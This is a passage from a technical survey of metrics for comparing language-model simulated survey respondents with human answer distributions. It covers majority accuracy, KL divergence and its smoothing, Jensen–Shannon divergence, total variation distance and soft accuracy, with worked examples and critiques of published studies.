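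A researcher who wants one answer per simulated person must also choose between accuracy and a realistic spread of answers. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rounded each model's average prediction to a single answer, the similarity between the model's and people's answer distributions ranged from 0.59 to 0.78, where 1 means identical. When they drew answers at random from the model's probabilities, the similarity rose to between 0.83 and 0.96. But if those probabilities are right, random draws match fewer people's answers than the most probable answer does, for the same reason that the mode-only model has the highest agreement rate.

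Some models do much worse than always guessing the most common answer. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, had the small model Llama 3.1 8B predict the stress levels of 3,025 employees on a five-point scale. It was right 16.7% of the time, while guessing the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.7% of the time.

Richer descriptions of people help somewhat. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) covers four datasets, some of which describe each person using earlier survey answers and personality measures. In all four, predicting that each person would give the average answer of the other participants was still more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on accuracy scales from 0 to 100.

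One possible explanation is that people answer partly at random, which no model could predict. Ahn and colleagues tested this using a dataset in which the same people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average answer was stable over that time. The model's predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation, so most of what it missed was predictable in principle.

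Even individual-level accuracy has a ceiling below 1 because people don't always repeat their own answers, and some studies adjust for this. Ahn and colleagues describe one in which researchers built simulated versions of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and other self-reports. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so the share of correct predictions was lower. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have been right 68% of the time.

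### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is a good measure when someone has to act on one answer. A website can't remove 60% of a comment because 60% of people find it toxic. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that the useful question in such cases is what share of people would agree with the decision. The agreement rate measures this share, and it is highest for the mode, the decision that the most people would accept. A model could match the human distribution perfectly and still make decisions that many people reject.

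This reasoning assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If leaving up a threat does far more harm than removing a harmless comment, a website may reasonably remove comments that only a minority considers threatening. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for such differences in harm.

Accuracy also makes sense when most disagreement comes from error. If annotators sometimes misread a question or click the wrong button, a model that matches their distribution reproduces their mistakes. Gordon and colleagues estimate how common such errors are from how often people contradict themselves when they label the same item twice. If a person has a chance f of giving a yes/no label other than their usual one, the chance that their two labels differ is 2f(1 − f). In one group of contested comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 18%.

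Gordon and colleagues used such estimates to adjust the scores of an ideal classifier that always gives the majority label:

| Task | Agreement with individual labels | After removing estimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small images | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of words in context | 98.7% | 99.7% |

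This classifier would score 100% on all four tasks if it were measured against the majority label. That score is close to the truth for word meanings, so ordinary accuracy works well there. For the credibility of articles, more than a third of people would still disagree with the classifier's decisions after the correction. The real share may be higher. Only the adult-content dataset had usable repeated labels, so Gordon and colleagues estimated errors in the other three from patterns across annotators. This method gave more optimistic results than repeated labels did where they could compare the two.

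Benchmark makers sometimes treat all disagreement as error when they calculate an upper bound on a model's accuracy. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, estimates that a single annotator gives the correct label 78% of the time. When two annotators agree, as they did for about 83% of the items, their label should be correct almost 92% of the time. Together, these estimates give an upper bound of 89%. The calculation assumes that each item has one correct label, but the organisers call the task highly subjective. Some of the remaining 11% may therefore reflect real differences in how people read stories.

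## Measuring with KL divergence and handling zero probabilities

KL divergence uses all of a model's probabilities, whereas majority accuracy uses only its top answer. A model gets a perfect score only if it matches the human distribution exactly. However, the score is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any answer that people chose. Researchers avoid this by adding a little probability to every answer, but the amount they add can affect the score more than the model's own probabilities do.

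### From log loss to KL divergence

Log loss measures how badly a model predicted one person's answer. If the person answers x, the log loss is −ln Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability the model gave x. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.61 if it is 0.01. As the probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

The average log loss over everyone who answered is the cross-entropy of P and Q:

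H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

On the worked item, the order-swapping model has a log loss of 0.916 for each person who answers A, 0.799 for B and 1.897 for C. Its cross-entropy is 0.55 × 0.916 + 0.30 × 0.799 + 0.15 × 1.897, or about 1.028 nats.

Even a perfect model has some loss, because it can't know which answer the next person will give. Its cross-entropy equals the entropy of P, which is 0.9746 on the worked item. KL divergence subtracts this unavoidable part and leaves the loss that comes from Q being wrong:

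KL(P||Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The order-swapping model therefore scores 1.0281 − 0.9746, or about 0.054. The uniform model scores 1.0986 − 0.9746, or about 0.124. The mode-only and tail-dropping models both score infinity, because 15% of people answered C and neither model ever does.

KL divergence can't be negative. The proof uses the fact that ln t is never greater than t − 1:

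−KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)] ≤ Σ P(x) [Q(x) / P(x) − 1] = Σ Q(x) − 1 ≤ 0

The sums run over the answers that people gave. Both sides are zero only if Q equals P, so a model can't improve its expected score by giving probabilities that differ from the human shares. A model can improve its agreement rate this way. On the worked item, lowering a perfect model's temperature to 0.5 raises its agreement rate but worsens its KL divergence from 0 to 0.095.

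### The two directions

Swapping P and Q gives a different measure. KL(P||Q) weights each answer by the share of people who gave it, so it is high mainly when the model misses answers that people give. KL(Q||P) uses the model's probabilities as weights instead, so it is high mainly when the model gives answers that people don't.

Suppose the worked item had a fourth option, D, that nobody chose. A model gives D a probability of 5% and divides the other 95% between A, B and C in the human proportions. KL(P||Q) is then only 0.051, but KL(Q||P) is infinite. The tail-dropping model is the reverse case:

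| Model | Weighted by human shares, KL from P to Q | Weighted by model probabilities, KL from Q to P |
|---|---|---|
| Order-swapping | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| Uniform | 0.124 | 0.134 |
| Tail-dropping | infinite | 0.167 |
| Mode-only | infinite | 0.598 |

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a thesis comparing language models with the World Values Survey, uses KL(P||Q) as its main measure because it shows when a model misses minority answers. On one question, 12% of French respondents said abortion is always justifiable, but Google's PaLM-540B gave that answer a probability of 0.5%. That answer alone adds 0.38 nats to the score. The same underestimate of 11.5 percentage points on an answer that 60% of people chose would add only 0.13 nats.

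This sensitivity is a drawback when a model gives an answer little probability for reasons unrelated to the question. Johnson found that the models sometimes gave almost no probability to labels containing the word "rather", such as "rather important", whatever the question was about. KL(P||Q) penalizes this as severely as a missing opinion. To correct for it, Johnson estimated how much probability the models gave each label without a real question, and divided the models' answer probabilities by those estimates before scoring. This probably makes the comparison more informative about opinions, but the result no longer describes the answers the model would give.

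Zhao and colleagues used the other direction, KL(Q||P), for numerical survey answers such as the length of a journey. They then converted the divergence D into a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better:

S = ln(1 + 1/D) / [1 + ln(1 + 1/D)]

On the worked item, this gives the order-swapping model 0.75, the uniform model 0.68, the tail-dropping model 0.66 and the mode-only model 0.50. The scale makes large differences look small. The mode-only model's divergence is about eleven times the order-swapping model's, but its score is still two-thirds as high.

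KL(P||Q) is usually the better choice when a model has to represent a population, since leaving out a minority is then a serious fault. KL(Q||P) would suit a study more concerned about simulated respondents holding views that no real person holds, but it is hard to use with small groups of annotators. If no annotator chose C on the worked item, even a model with the true probabilities would score infinity.

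### Zero probabilities

Meister and colleagues chose total variation distance over KL divergence for their benchmark partly because of how KL divergence handles zero probabilities. In their example, people split 60%, 35% and 5% between three options, and the model gives 60%, 40% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.05, but the KL divergence is infinite. Meister and colleagues point out that such zeros arise naturally in both survey samples and models' answers.

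With an infinite score, we can't distinguish a model that could never give an answer from one that happened not to give it in a small sample. An infinite score also makes the average over many questions infinite, so a single zero can hide the model's results on all the other questions.

The usual remedy is smoothing. One method mixes a small share ε of the uniform distribution into both P and Q:

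P′(x) = (1 − ε) P(x) + ε/K

Q′(x) = (1 − ε) Q(x) + ε/K

Here K is the number of possible answers. With ε at 1%, the tail-dropping model's probability for C rises from zero to 0.33%. A perfect model still scores zero, because P and Q change in the same way. The scores on the worked item depend heavily on ε:

| Uniform share mixed in | Order-swapping | Uniform | Tail-dropping | Mode-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
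| 10% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 2.63 |

Reducing ε barely changes the scores of models that give every answer. For the others, each tenfold cut raises the score by about 2.3 nats (ln 10) times the share of people whose answer the model never gives. That share is 15% for the tail-dropping model and 45% for the mode-only model, so their scores rise by about 0.35 and 1.04 nats. A small enough ε can make either score arbitrarily large.

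The models' ranking changes less with ε than their scores do. Both models with zeros score worse than the uniform model at every level in the table, and the tail-dropping model only scores better than it when ε exceeds about 22%, far more than anyone would normally use. KL divergence penalizes a model so heavily for ruling out a rare answer that the tail-dropping model scores worse even though it is informative about A and B and the uniform model is uninformative. Such penalties probably also help to explain why a uniform baseline scored better than all nine language models on one of Nie and colleagues' test sets.

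Smoothing doesn't always favour the uniform distribution. In Meister and colleagues' example, with 1% mixed in, the model scores 0.10 and the uniform distribution scores 0.27. The missing answer has a share of only 5%, and the model is nearly right about the other two.

### When the smoothing decides the score

Some studies smooth so little that the scores mostly reflect the number of zeros. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models with eight or nine billion parameters simulate 100 members of Understanding Society, a long-running survey of British households. Their method, LifeMem, gives each simulated person a memory of past life events and further trains a small part of the model on those events. They compared it with eight other methods. The simplest, Direct, gives the model only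 the question.

To avoid zero probabilities, Wang and colleagues added 10⁻⁹ to each answer's count, for both real and simulated people. An answer that none of 100 simulated people gave then gets a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ and a log loss of about 25 nats. On the worked item, this smoothing would give the tail-dropping model a score of 3.4 and the mode-only model 10.4.

The Direct method scored between 15.4 and 16.0 with the three models. It gave the model no information about the individual person, and the temperature was zero, so all 100 simulated people should have given the same answer to each question. On this scale, a score of 15.4 suggests that roughly two-thirds of real people gave a different answer from the simulated people. If Wang and colleagues had added half a person to each count instead, the same answers would have scored around 3.

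LifeMem had the lowest KL divergence with every model, between 2.0 and 3.5. But a uniform distribution over K possible answers scores ln K − H(P), which is at most ln K, or 1.79 for six answers. If the questions had six answers or fewer, a uniform distribution would have scored better than LifeMem and every other method in the study. Wang and colleagues don't report this baseline.

Their other measures make it more likely that LifeMem is a real improvement. For example, they calculated the chance that two people from the same demographic group answer differently, for both real and simulated people. When the models had only a demographic profile of each person, the average gap between the real and simulated figures was 0.35 to 0.38. LifeMem reduced it to between 0.23 and 0.29. This measure has no logarithms, so tiny probabilities can't dominate it.

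### Choosing and reporting the amount

When Q comes from counting a model's answers, the amount of smoothing should reflect how many answers there are. A common rule adds a fixed number α to each count. *An audio-to-analysis pipeline with certified transcription for information-theoretic profiling* (2026) studies piano music, where some notes never occur in a sample. It uses α = 0.5, which it explains distorts the shares less than adding 1 does. It also checks whether its results change with α, which is good practice for comparisons with human answers too.

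Adding α to each of K counts from n draws mixes the observed shares with a uniform distribution, which gets a weight of Kα / (n + Kα). Suppose ten draws on the worked item produce six As, four Bs and no Cs. With α = 0.5, the uniform distribution gets a weight of 13%, and the smoothed probabilities are 0.57, 0.39 and 0.04. Their KL divergence from the human shares is 0.09. If 100 draws produced the same proportions, the weight would fall to 1.5% and the KL divergence would rise to 0.38.

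The higher score is reasonable, because 100 draws without a C are much stronger evidence that the model never answers C. With 0.000000001 added to each count, the two samples would score 3.0 and 3.4, so even ten draws would count as near proof that the model never answers C. The example shows why researchers shouldn't compare KL scores from studies with different numbers of draws, even if both used the same α. Small samples also tend to make KL scores too high.

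Q needs no smoothing if it comes from token probabilities and the researcher can see all of them. If the model instead states whole percentages, "0%" could mean anything below half a percent, so a floor of a few tenths of a percent would fit better than 10⁻¹¹.

Studies also differ in the base of the logarithm. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles that models say they follow with the choices they make, uses base 10 and adds 0.001 to each probability in the denominator. In its example, the divergence between a 50/50 distribution and an 81.8/18.2 distribution is 0.111. The same calculation gives 0.256 in nats (base e) and 0.369 in bits (base 2), so a reader who didn't know the base could mistake these for different results.

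Another small fault in the smoothing in *Alignment Revisited* is that it adds 0.001 to each probability without rescaling. The probabilities then add up to more than 1, so two identical distributions score slightly below zero. The error hardly matters in the paper's example, but it grows with the number of possible answers. Rescaling after the addition would fix it.

At a minimum, a paper should report the direction of the divergence, the base of the logarithm, the smoothing rule and the score of a uniform baseline under the same rule. It should also repeat the calculation with at least one other amount of smoothing. If the order of the models changes, the data don't support a ranking by KL divergence.

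Jensen–Shannon divergence is a common alternative that needs no smoothing. It compares P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and equals half of KL(P||M) plus half of KL(Q||M). M includes every answer that either distribution includes, and P(x) is never more than twice M(x), so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats (1 bit). On the worked item, the order-swapping model scores 0.013, the uniform model 0.032, the tail-dropping model 0.056 and the mode-only model 0.189. Smoothed KL divergence ranks the models in the same order, but here a missing answer can raise the score only by a limited amount. Some papers instead report the square root, properly called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which, unlike the divergence, satisfies the triangle inequality. When the divergence is small, the distance is much larger. Chen and colleagues' divergences of 0.011 and 0.090, for example, correspond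 to distances of 0.10 and 0.30.

### Comparing models with one answer per question

To calculate a model's KL divergence, researchers need P, and so they need many people's answers to each question. To find out which of two models has the lower KL divergence, they need only one answer per question. The entropy of P is the same for both models, so it cancels:

KL(P||Q₁) − KL(P||Q₂) = H(P, Q₁) − H(P, Q₂)

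Cross-entropy is a model's average log loss over people's answers, so the log loss on one randomly chosen person's answer is an unbiased estimate of it. A researcher can therefore compare two models by asking 1,000 different questions, each to one randomly chosen person, and calculating each model's average log loss.

The worked item shows why this works. The uniform model's log loss is 0.18 higher than the order-swapping model's if the person answers A, 0.30 higher if they answer B, and 0.80 lower if they answer C. Weighting these differences by 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 gives 0.071, which is the difference between the models' KL scores of 0.124 and 0.054 before rounding. A single answer can favor the model with the worse KL score, as C does here. With about 110 answers to questions like this one, the expected difference would be twice its standard error.

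The same identity holds for ordinary text. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) proves that a language model's average log loss on a text is the sum of the entropy of the words that follow each context in that text and the KL divergence between those words' distribution and the model's predictions. Researchers rarely know how large the entropy is, but they can ignore it when comparing two language models on the same text.

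The shortcut doesn't measure how good either model is. An average log loss of 1.03 is close to perfect on the worked item, where the minimum is 0.97, but it would be terrible on a question that 99% of people answer the same way. Zeros are also still a problem, because if even one person gives an answer to which the model gave zero probability, the model's average log loss is infinite. But researchers can use log loss to compare models on the many datasets that contain only one answer per question.

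### The case against cross-entropy

*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes a competition on annotator disagreement in which teams predicted how annotators' labels would split on four datasets. The official ranking used each team's lowest cross-entropy. In *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) argue that cross-entropy was a poor choice. They list properties a good measure should have and test four measures against them.

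Two of the four are cross-entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q, which is twice the total variation distance. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For questions with two possible answers, Rizzi and colleagues reach these verdicts:

| Property | Cross-entropy | Manhattan and Euclidean | Jensen–Shannon |
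|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: swapping P and Q doesn't change the score | no | yes | yes |
| Boundedness: the score stays within fixed limits | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle inequality: going through a third distribution is never shorter | no | yes | yes |
| Transitivity: if Q is closer to P than R is, Q and R are closer together than P and R | no | yes | no |
| Sum invariance: shifting P and Q by the same amount doesn't raise the score | no | yes | no |
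| A perfect match gets the lowest score for that P | yes | yes | yes |
| A smaller absolute error gets a lower score | no | yes | no |
| All perfect matches get the same score | no | yes | yes |
| Scale sensitivity: scaling P and Q by a constant has a limited effect on the score | no | yes | yes |

The paper's examples show that cross-entropy is not symmetric and violates the triangle inequality. If people split 83/17 and a model predicts 50/50, the cross-entropy is 0.6931, but with the two distributions swapped it is 0.9791. The cross-entropy from 70/30 to 100/0 is 8.2893, while the cross-entropies from 70/30 to 95/5 and from 95/5 to 100/0 add up to only 2.3162.

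In a third example, a model that correctly predicts a 50/50 split gets a cross-entropy of 0.6931, and one that correctly predicts a 90/10 split gets 0.3251. Rizzi and colleagues call this unfair. This is a good objection to comparing raw cross-entropy scores across questions, but it doesn't apply to KL divergence, which subtracts the entropy of the human distribution. Each score here equals that entropy, so both models have a KL divergence of zero.

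In their strongest example, people split 90/10, one model predicts 100/0, and another predicts 70/30. The first model is off by 10 percentage points on each answer and the second by 20, yet the first has a cross-entropy of 2.7631 and the second only 0.4414. Subtracting the entropy doesn't help, because it lowers both scores by 0.3251.

The true cross-entropy is infinite, however. The reported 2.7631 is exactly 0.1 × ln(10¹²), so the calculation must have replaced the zero with a floor of 10⁻¹². A floor of 10⁻⁶ would have given a score of 1.38, and a floor of 2% would have given 0.41, making the first model the winner. The 8.2893 in the triangle example comes from the same 10⁻¹² floor. Rizzi and colleagues say that the method of keeping cross-entropy finite greatly affects the range of scores, but they still mark cross-entropy as bounded.

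Reversing the order in the 90/10 example takes a floor above about 1.4%, so ordinary smoothing doesn't remove the disagreement between the measures. The disagreement comes from a choice about which errors matter. Two of the properties, sum invariance and lower scores for smaller absolute errors, require the same penalty for a ten-point gap everywhere on the scale. Cross-entropy can't satisfy them, because it penalizes predicting 0% for something that happens 10% of the time much more than predicting 40% for something that happens 50% of the time.

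Both views are defensible. A pollster who wants to know how many percentage points an estimate is off by should prefer equal penalties. A researcher simulating a population may care more that a tenth of it is missing. The properties are based on the pollster's view, so they can't be used to justify it.

Some of the other requirements are also weak grounds for rejecting a measure. A measure doesn't obviously need to treat P and Q symmetrically, because P is the reference and Q is the distribution being tested. Scale sensitivity involves multiplying P and Q by a constant, after which they no longer add up to 1 and so aren't distributions.

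The verdict that Manhattan and Euclidean distance are transitive is wrong. Suppose P is 50/50, Q is 30/70 and R is 75/25. The Manhattan distance from P is 0.4 for Q and 0.5 for R, so transitivity requires Q and R to be less than 0.5 apart. They are 0.9 apart, because they lie on opposite sides of P. Euclidean distance fails in the same way. No sensible measure of error should be transitive in this sense, since two models can both be fairly close to the truth while erring in opposite directions.

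Rizzi and colleagues define the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the values they print are its square root. For 90/10 against 70/30, for example, they print 0.1801, while the divergence is 0.032. This also explains why they could say the measure satisfies the triangle inequality, which holds for the square root but not for the divergence.

### Re-ranking the 2023 competition

To see whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Rizzi and colleagues recalculated the 2023 rankings with all four measures. The competition's datasets concerned hate speech, offensive language, sexism and similar subjects, and each had two possible labels. The results below are averages over the four datasets:

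| Measures compared | Teams whose rank changed | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and Manhattan | 79% | 2.1 places |
| Cross-entropy and Euclidean | 73% | 2.0 places |
| Cross-entropy and Jensen–Shannon | 75% | 2.0 places |
| Manhattan and Jensen–Shannon | 21% | 0.4 places |
| Euclidean and Jensen–Shannon | 23% | 0.4 places |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 2% | 0.1 places |

With two possible answers, Manhattan and Euclidean distance should produce the same ranking, apart from details such as rounding and ties. An error of d on each answer gives a Manhattan distance of 2d and a Euclidean distance of about 1.41d, so one is always a fixed multiple of the other. Their agreement makes cross-entropy look like the exception, but it isn't independent evidence for either distance.

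Cross-entropy probably ranks teams differently because of a small number of very confident mistakes. With a floor of 10⁻¹², a model that gives zero probability to a label that every annotator chose gets a loss of 27.6 on that item. Ten such mistakes in 1,000 items would add 0.28 to a team's average, enough to outweigh many small improvements on other items. The entropy term can't explain the difference in ranking. All teams predicted the same items, so the term adds the same amount to every team's average, and KL divergence would rank the teams in the same order as cross-entropy.

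The re-ranking therefore shows that the choice matters, but not which ranking was better. Deciding that would require an outside standard, such as how useful moderators found each system's predictions. Rizzi and colleagues also note that they examined only one competition. Repeating the cross-entropy ranking with floors of 0.1% and 1% would be a useful check. If most of the differences disappeared, the problem would lie more in the floor than in the measure.

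### More than two answers

Rizzi and colleagues are less satisfied with Manhattan and Euclidean distance when a question has more than two answers, because neither guarantees that a prediction with the right top answer will score better than one with the wrong top answer. In one example, people split 0%, 10%, 40% and 50% across four answers. A model that predicts 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% has the right top answer and a Euclidean distance of 0.2. A model that predicts 0%, 10%, 50% and 40% has the wrong top answer but a smaller distance of 0.14.

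KL divergence is also lower for the second model, at 0.02 compared with 0.16 for the first. This seems right because the second model only swaps two nearly equal shares, while the first gets all four wrong. On the worked item, the proposed rule would rank the mode-only model above the order-swapping model, which is the main fault of majority accuracy. Researchers who care about the top answer can report majority accuracy separately.

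Another example shows a weakness in Euclidean distance. People split 30/70 between the last two of six answers. One model spreads its probability evenly over the other four, so it never gives an answer that people chose. Another always gives the answer that 30% of people chose. Euclidean distance ranks the first model as closer to people (0.911 versus 0.99), while Manhattan distance correctly ranks the second as closer (1.4 versus 2). Without smoothing, KL divergence is infinite for both models, so it can't rank them. With any ordinary amount of smoothing, it also ranks the second as closer.

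Rizzi and colleagues also object to measures that ignore how a model distributes its mistakes. Suppose everyone gives the same answer and two models each give it a probability of 80%. The first model puts the remaining 20% on a single wrong answer, and the second spreads it evenly over four. Manhattan distance is 0.4 for both, and Euclidean distance is lower for the second (0.22 versus 0.28), although Rizzi and colleagues consider the first more realistic. KL divergence is 0.22 for both, because here it depends only on the probability of the answer that people gave.

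None of these measures accounts for some wrong answers being closer to the truth than others. On a rating scale, for example, 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is. In response to this and to Rizzi and colleagues' findings, Leonardelli and colleagues, who organised the 2025 competition, replaced cross-entropy with average Manhattan distance on two datasets and with Wasserstein distance on the datasets that used rating scales.

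## Measuring with total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) is half of the Manhattan distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. It stays finite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that people chose, so it needs no smoothing. However, it can give the same score to models with very different faults. When only a few people answered each question, it can also rank an inaccurate model above a perfect one.

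For the tail-dropping model on the worked item, the differences of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 add up to 0.30, and the TV is half of that, 0.15. In the table, a plus sign means the model gives an answer more often than people do.

| Model | A | B | C | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-dropping | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Order-swapping | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Uniform | −0.217 | +0.033 | +0.183 | 0.217 |
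| Mode-only | +0.45 | −0.30 | −0.15 | 0.45 |

### Three ways to read the number

*RADIUS* (2026), which proposes a set of measures for simulated surveys, explains TV as the share of probability that has to move for one distribution to match the other. The tail-dropping model has 0.05 too much on A and 0.10 too much on B, so it would match the human distribution if that 0.15 moved to C. The formula halves the sum of the differences because it counts each amount twice, once at the answer it leaves and once at the answer it reaches. If the model simulated 1,000 people, about 150 would have to change their answers.

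TV is also the model's largest error about any set of answers, such as "B or C":

TV(P, Q) = max |P(S) − Q(S)|

Here S can be any set of answers. The maximum comes from the set of all answers that the model gives too rarely. For the mode-only model, these are B and C, which 45% of people chose and the model never gives. If a model's TV is 0.15, none of its estimated shares is off by more than 15 percentage points, even for several answers combined. *SimBench* mentions this link to the largest possible error as an advantage of TV over Jensen–Shannon divergence. If each answer has a value between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of extra income that a household would spend, the model's average also differs from the human average by at most the TV.

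Finally, TV determines how well a judge could tell one model answer from one human answer. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the judge sees an answer from the model or from a random person, and the judge knows both distributions. The best strategy is to guess "person" if the answer is more common among people and "model" if it is more common in the model's distribution. The chance of being right is

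½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ + TV(P, Q)/2

The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them. With the tail-dropping model, the judge guesses "model" after A or B and "person" after C, and is right with probability ½ × (0.60 + 0.40 + 0.15), or 57.5%. With the mode-only model, the judge is right 72.5% of the time. Unlike this judge, interrogators in a real Turing test see a whole conversation and don't know how common each answer is.

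### What equal scores hide

The tail-dropping and order-swapping models have the same TV, but they would mislead a researcher in different ways. The tail-dropping model puts the answers in the right order but leaves out 15% of the population. The order-swapping model leaves nobody out, but a pollster who relied on it would announce the wrong winner. The tail-dropping model scores much better on majority accuracy (1 versus 0), and the order-swapping model scores much better on KL divergence (0.054 versus infinity). Their TVs are equal because TV only measures how much probability is in the wrong place.

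The tail-dropping model is also easier to tell from people than the order-swapping model once the judge sees more than one answer. Suppose the judge sees 20 answers that all come from people or all come from the model. The tail-dropping model never answers C, so a single C rules it out, and 20 random people would include no C only 4% of the time. The judge would therefore be right 98% of the time. The order-swapping model gives every answer that people give, so no single answer rules it out, and the judge would be right only about 77% of the time. Simulations usually produce many answers, so this difference matters in practice.

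Some studies check the top answer separately. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of errors that simulated respondents share, sets a margin of 0.15 for the TV between distributions and requires an exact match on the most common answer. Both models are exactly at the margin, but only the tail-dropping model has the right top answer. A study could also catch the tail-dropping model's fault by reporting the share of people whose answer the model never gives.

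TV also ignores the order of answers on a rating scale, so *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses it only for categorical answers and uses Wasserstein distance for numerical ones. Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models beat the uniform baseline in 11 of 21 comparisons under TV but in 20 under Wasserstein distance, because Wasserstein distance penalises near misses less.

### How TV relates to KL divergence

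Pinsker's inequality limits how large TV can be for a given KL divergence in nats:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P||Q) / 2)

The order-swapping model has a KL divergence of 0.0535. The square root of half that is 0.164, slightly above the actual TV of 0.15. Swapping P and Q doesn't change TV, so the inequality also holds for KL(Q||P). For the mode-only model, KL(Q||P) is 0.598, which gives an upper limit of 0.547 on TV, and the actual TV is 0.45.

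A model with a low KL divergence must therefore have a low TV as well. But from a KL divergence of 2 nats upwards, the upper limit on TV is 1 or more, and TV can never exceed 1 anyway. LifeMem, a method that gives simulated people a memory of life events, has KL divergences of 2.0 to 3.5, so the limit doesn't narrow down its TV.

A small TV doesn't limit how large KL divergence can be if the model can give zero probability to an answer, because KL divergence is then infinite even if very few people chose that answer. For example, if a model matches the human distribution except that it moves all the probability from an answer chosen by 1% of people to another answer, its TV is only 0.01 but its KL divergence is infinite.

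There is a limit if every answer has a model probability of at least q. Because ln t is never greater than t − 1,

KL(P||Q) ≤ Σ P(x) [P(x)/Q(x) − 1] = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² / Q(x)

No single gap between P and Q is larger than the TV, and the gaps add up to twice the TV, so the squared gaps add up to at most 2TV². This gives

KL(P||Q) ≤ 2 TV(P, Q)² / q

For the order-swapping model, the smallest probability q is 0.15 and the limit on KL divergence is 0.30, well above the actual 0.054. The limit grows without bound as q approaches zero. A good TV score is therefore weak evidence about KL divergence unless the researcher also knows q.

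### Soft accuracy

TV sometimes appears under another name. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose a measure called soft accuracy. The journal *Computational Linguistics* published the paper in 2026. The idea comes from the analysis of satellite images, where one patch of an image can be partly land and partly water. Averaged over N questions, it is

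Soft accuracy = (1/N) Σ min(P(x), Q(x))

The sum runs over all answers to all questions. For the tail-dropping model on the worked item, it is 0.55 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.85. Kurniawan and colleagues interpret such a score to mean that the model predicts 85% of the human distribution correctly. If everyone agrees on every question and the model always gives a single answer to each, soft accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

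Soft accuracy equals 1 minus the average TV. For each answer, the smaller of the model and human probabilities is their average minus half the absolute difference between them. Over all the answers to a question, the averages sum to 1 and the half-differences sum to the TV. A soft accuracy of 0.80 is therefore the same result as an average TV of 0.20.

Kurniawan and colleagues also prove that soft accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. Before seeing an answer, the judge from earlier has one bit of uncertainty about whether it comes from a person or the model. Seeing the answer reduces that uncertainty, on average, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The best judge's error rate is at most half of the remaining uncertainty, by a known theorem. That error rate is ½ − TV/2, which is half of the soft accuracy, so doubling both sides gives the result.

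| Model | Soft accuracy | 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tail-dropping | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Order-swapping | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Uniform | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Mode-only | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Kurniawan and colleagues consider the higher scores potentially misleading. In their example, people split 50/50 and a model predicts 20/80. Its soft accuracy is 0.70, but its score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence is above 0.9, close to the maximum. The warning is fair for readers who see only one number, but the score of a uniform guess on the same questions would give them the context they need. A more serious problem is that the two measures can disagree about which model is better. In the table, the uniform model scores lower than the tail-dropping model on soft accuracy but higher on the Jensen–Shannon measure.

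### Does soft accuracy agree with other judgements?

To see how soft accuracy relates to ordinary accuracy, Kurniawan and colleagues generated 500 random pairs of human and model answers, each covering 1,000 questions. They varied the number of possible answers and whether the distributions were spread out or concentrated on a few answers. The correlations between soft and ordinary accuracy were as follows:

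| Human distributions | Model distributions | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Spread out | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Spread out | Concentrated | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Concentrated | Spread out | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Only one of the eight correlations is above 0.3. Soft accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon measure, by contrast, had correlations between 0.92 and 0.98.

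These figures probably understate how closely soft and ordinary accuracy agree for real models. The simulated models guessed at random, without information about the human answers, so the correlations only reflect whether guesses that scored well by luck on one measure also did so on the other. Real models differ in skill, and a more skilful model will often do better on both. The simulation still shows that the two measures can diverge, as with the order-swapping model.

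Kurniawan and colleagues also compared the measures with expert opinion. They trained models in 13 ways to predict which of 33 areas of law applied to a request for legal help. Practising lawyers then saw the outputs of two methods for the same request and chose the more accurate one. The researchers ranked the methods using about 1,200 of these judgements. Because a request can involve several areas of law, they used a soft version of the F1 score, which equals soft accuracy when each item has only one label.

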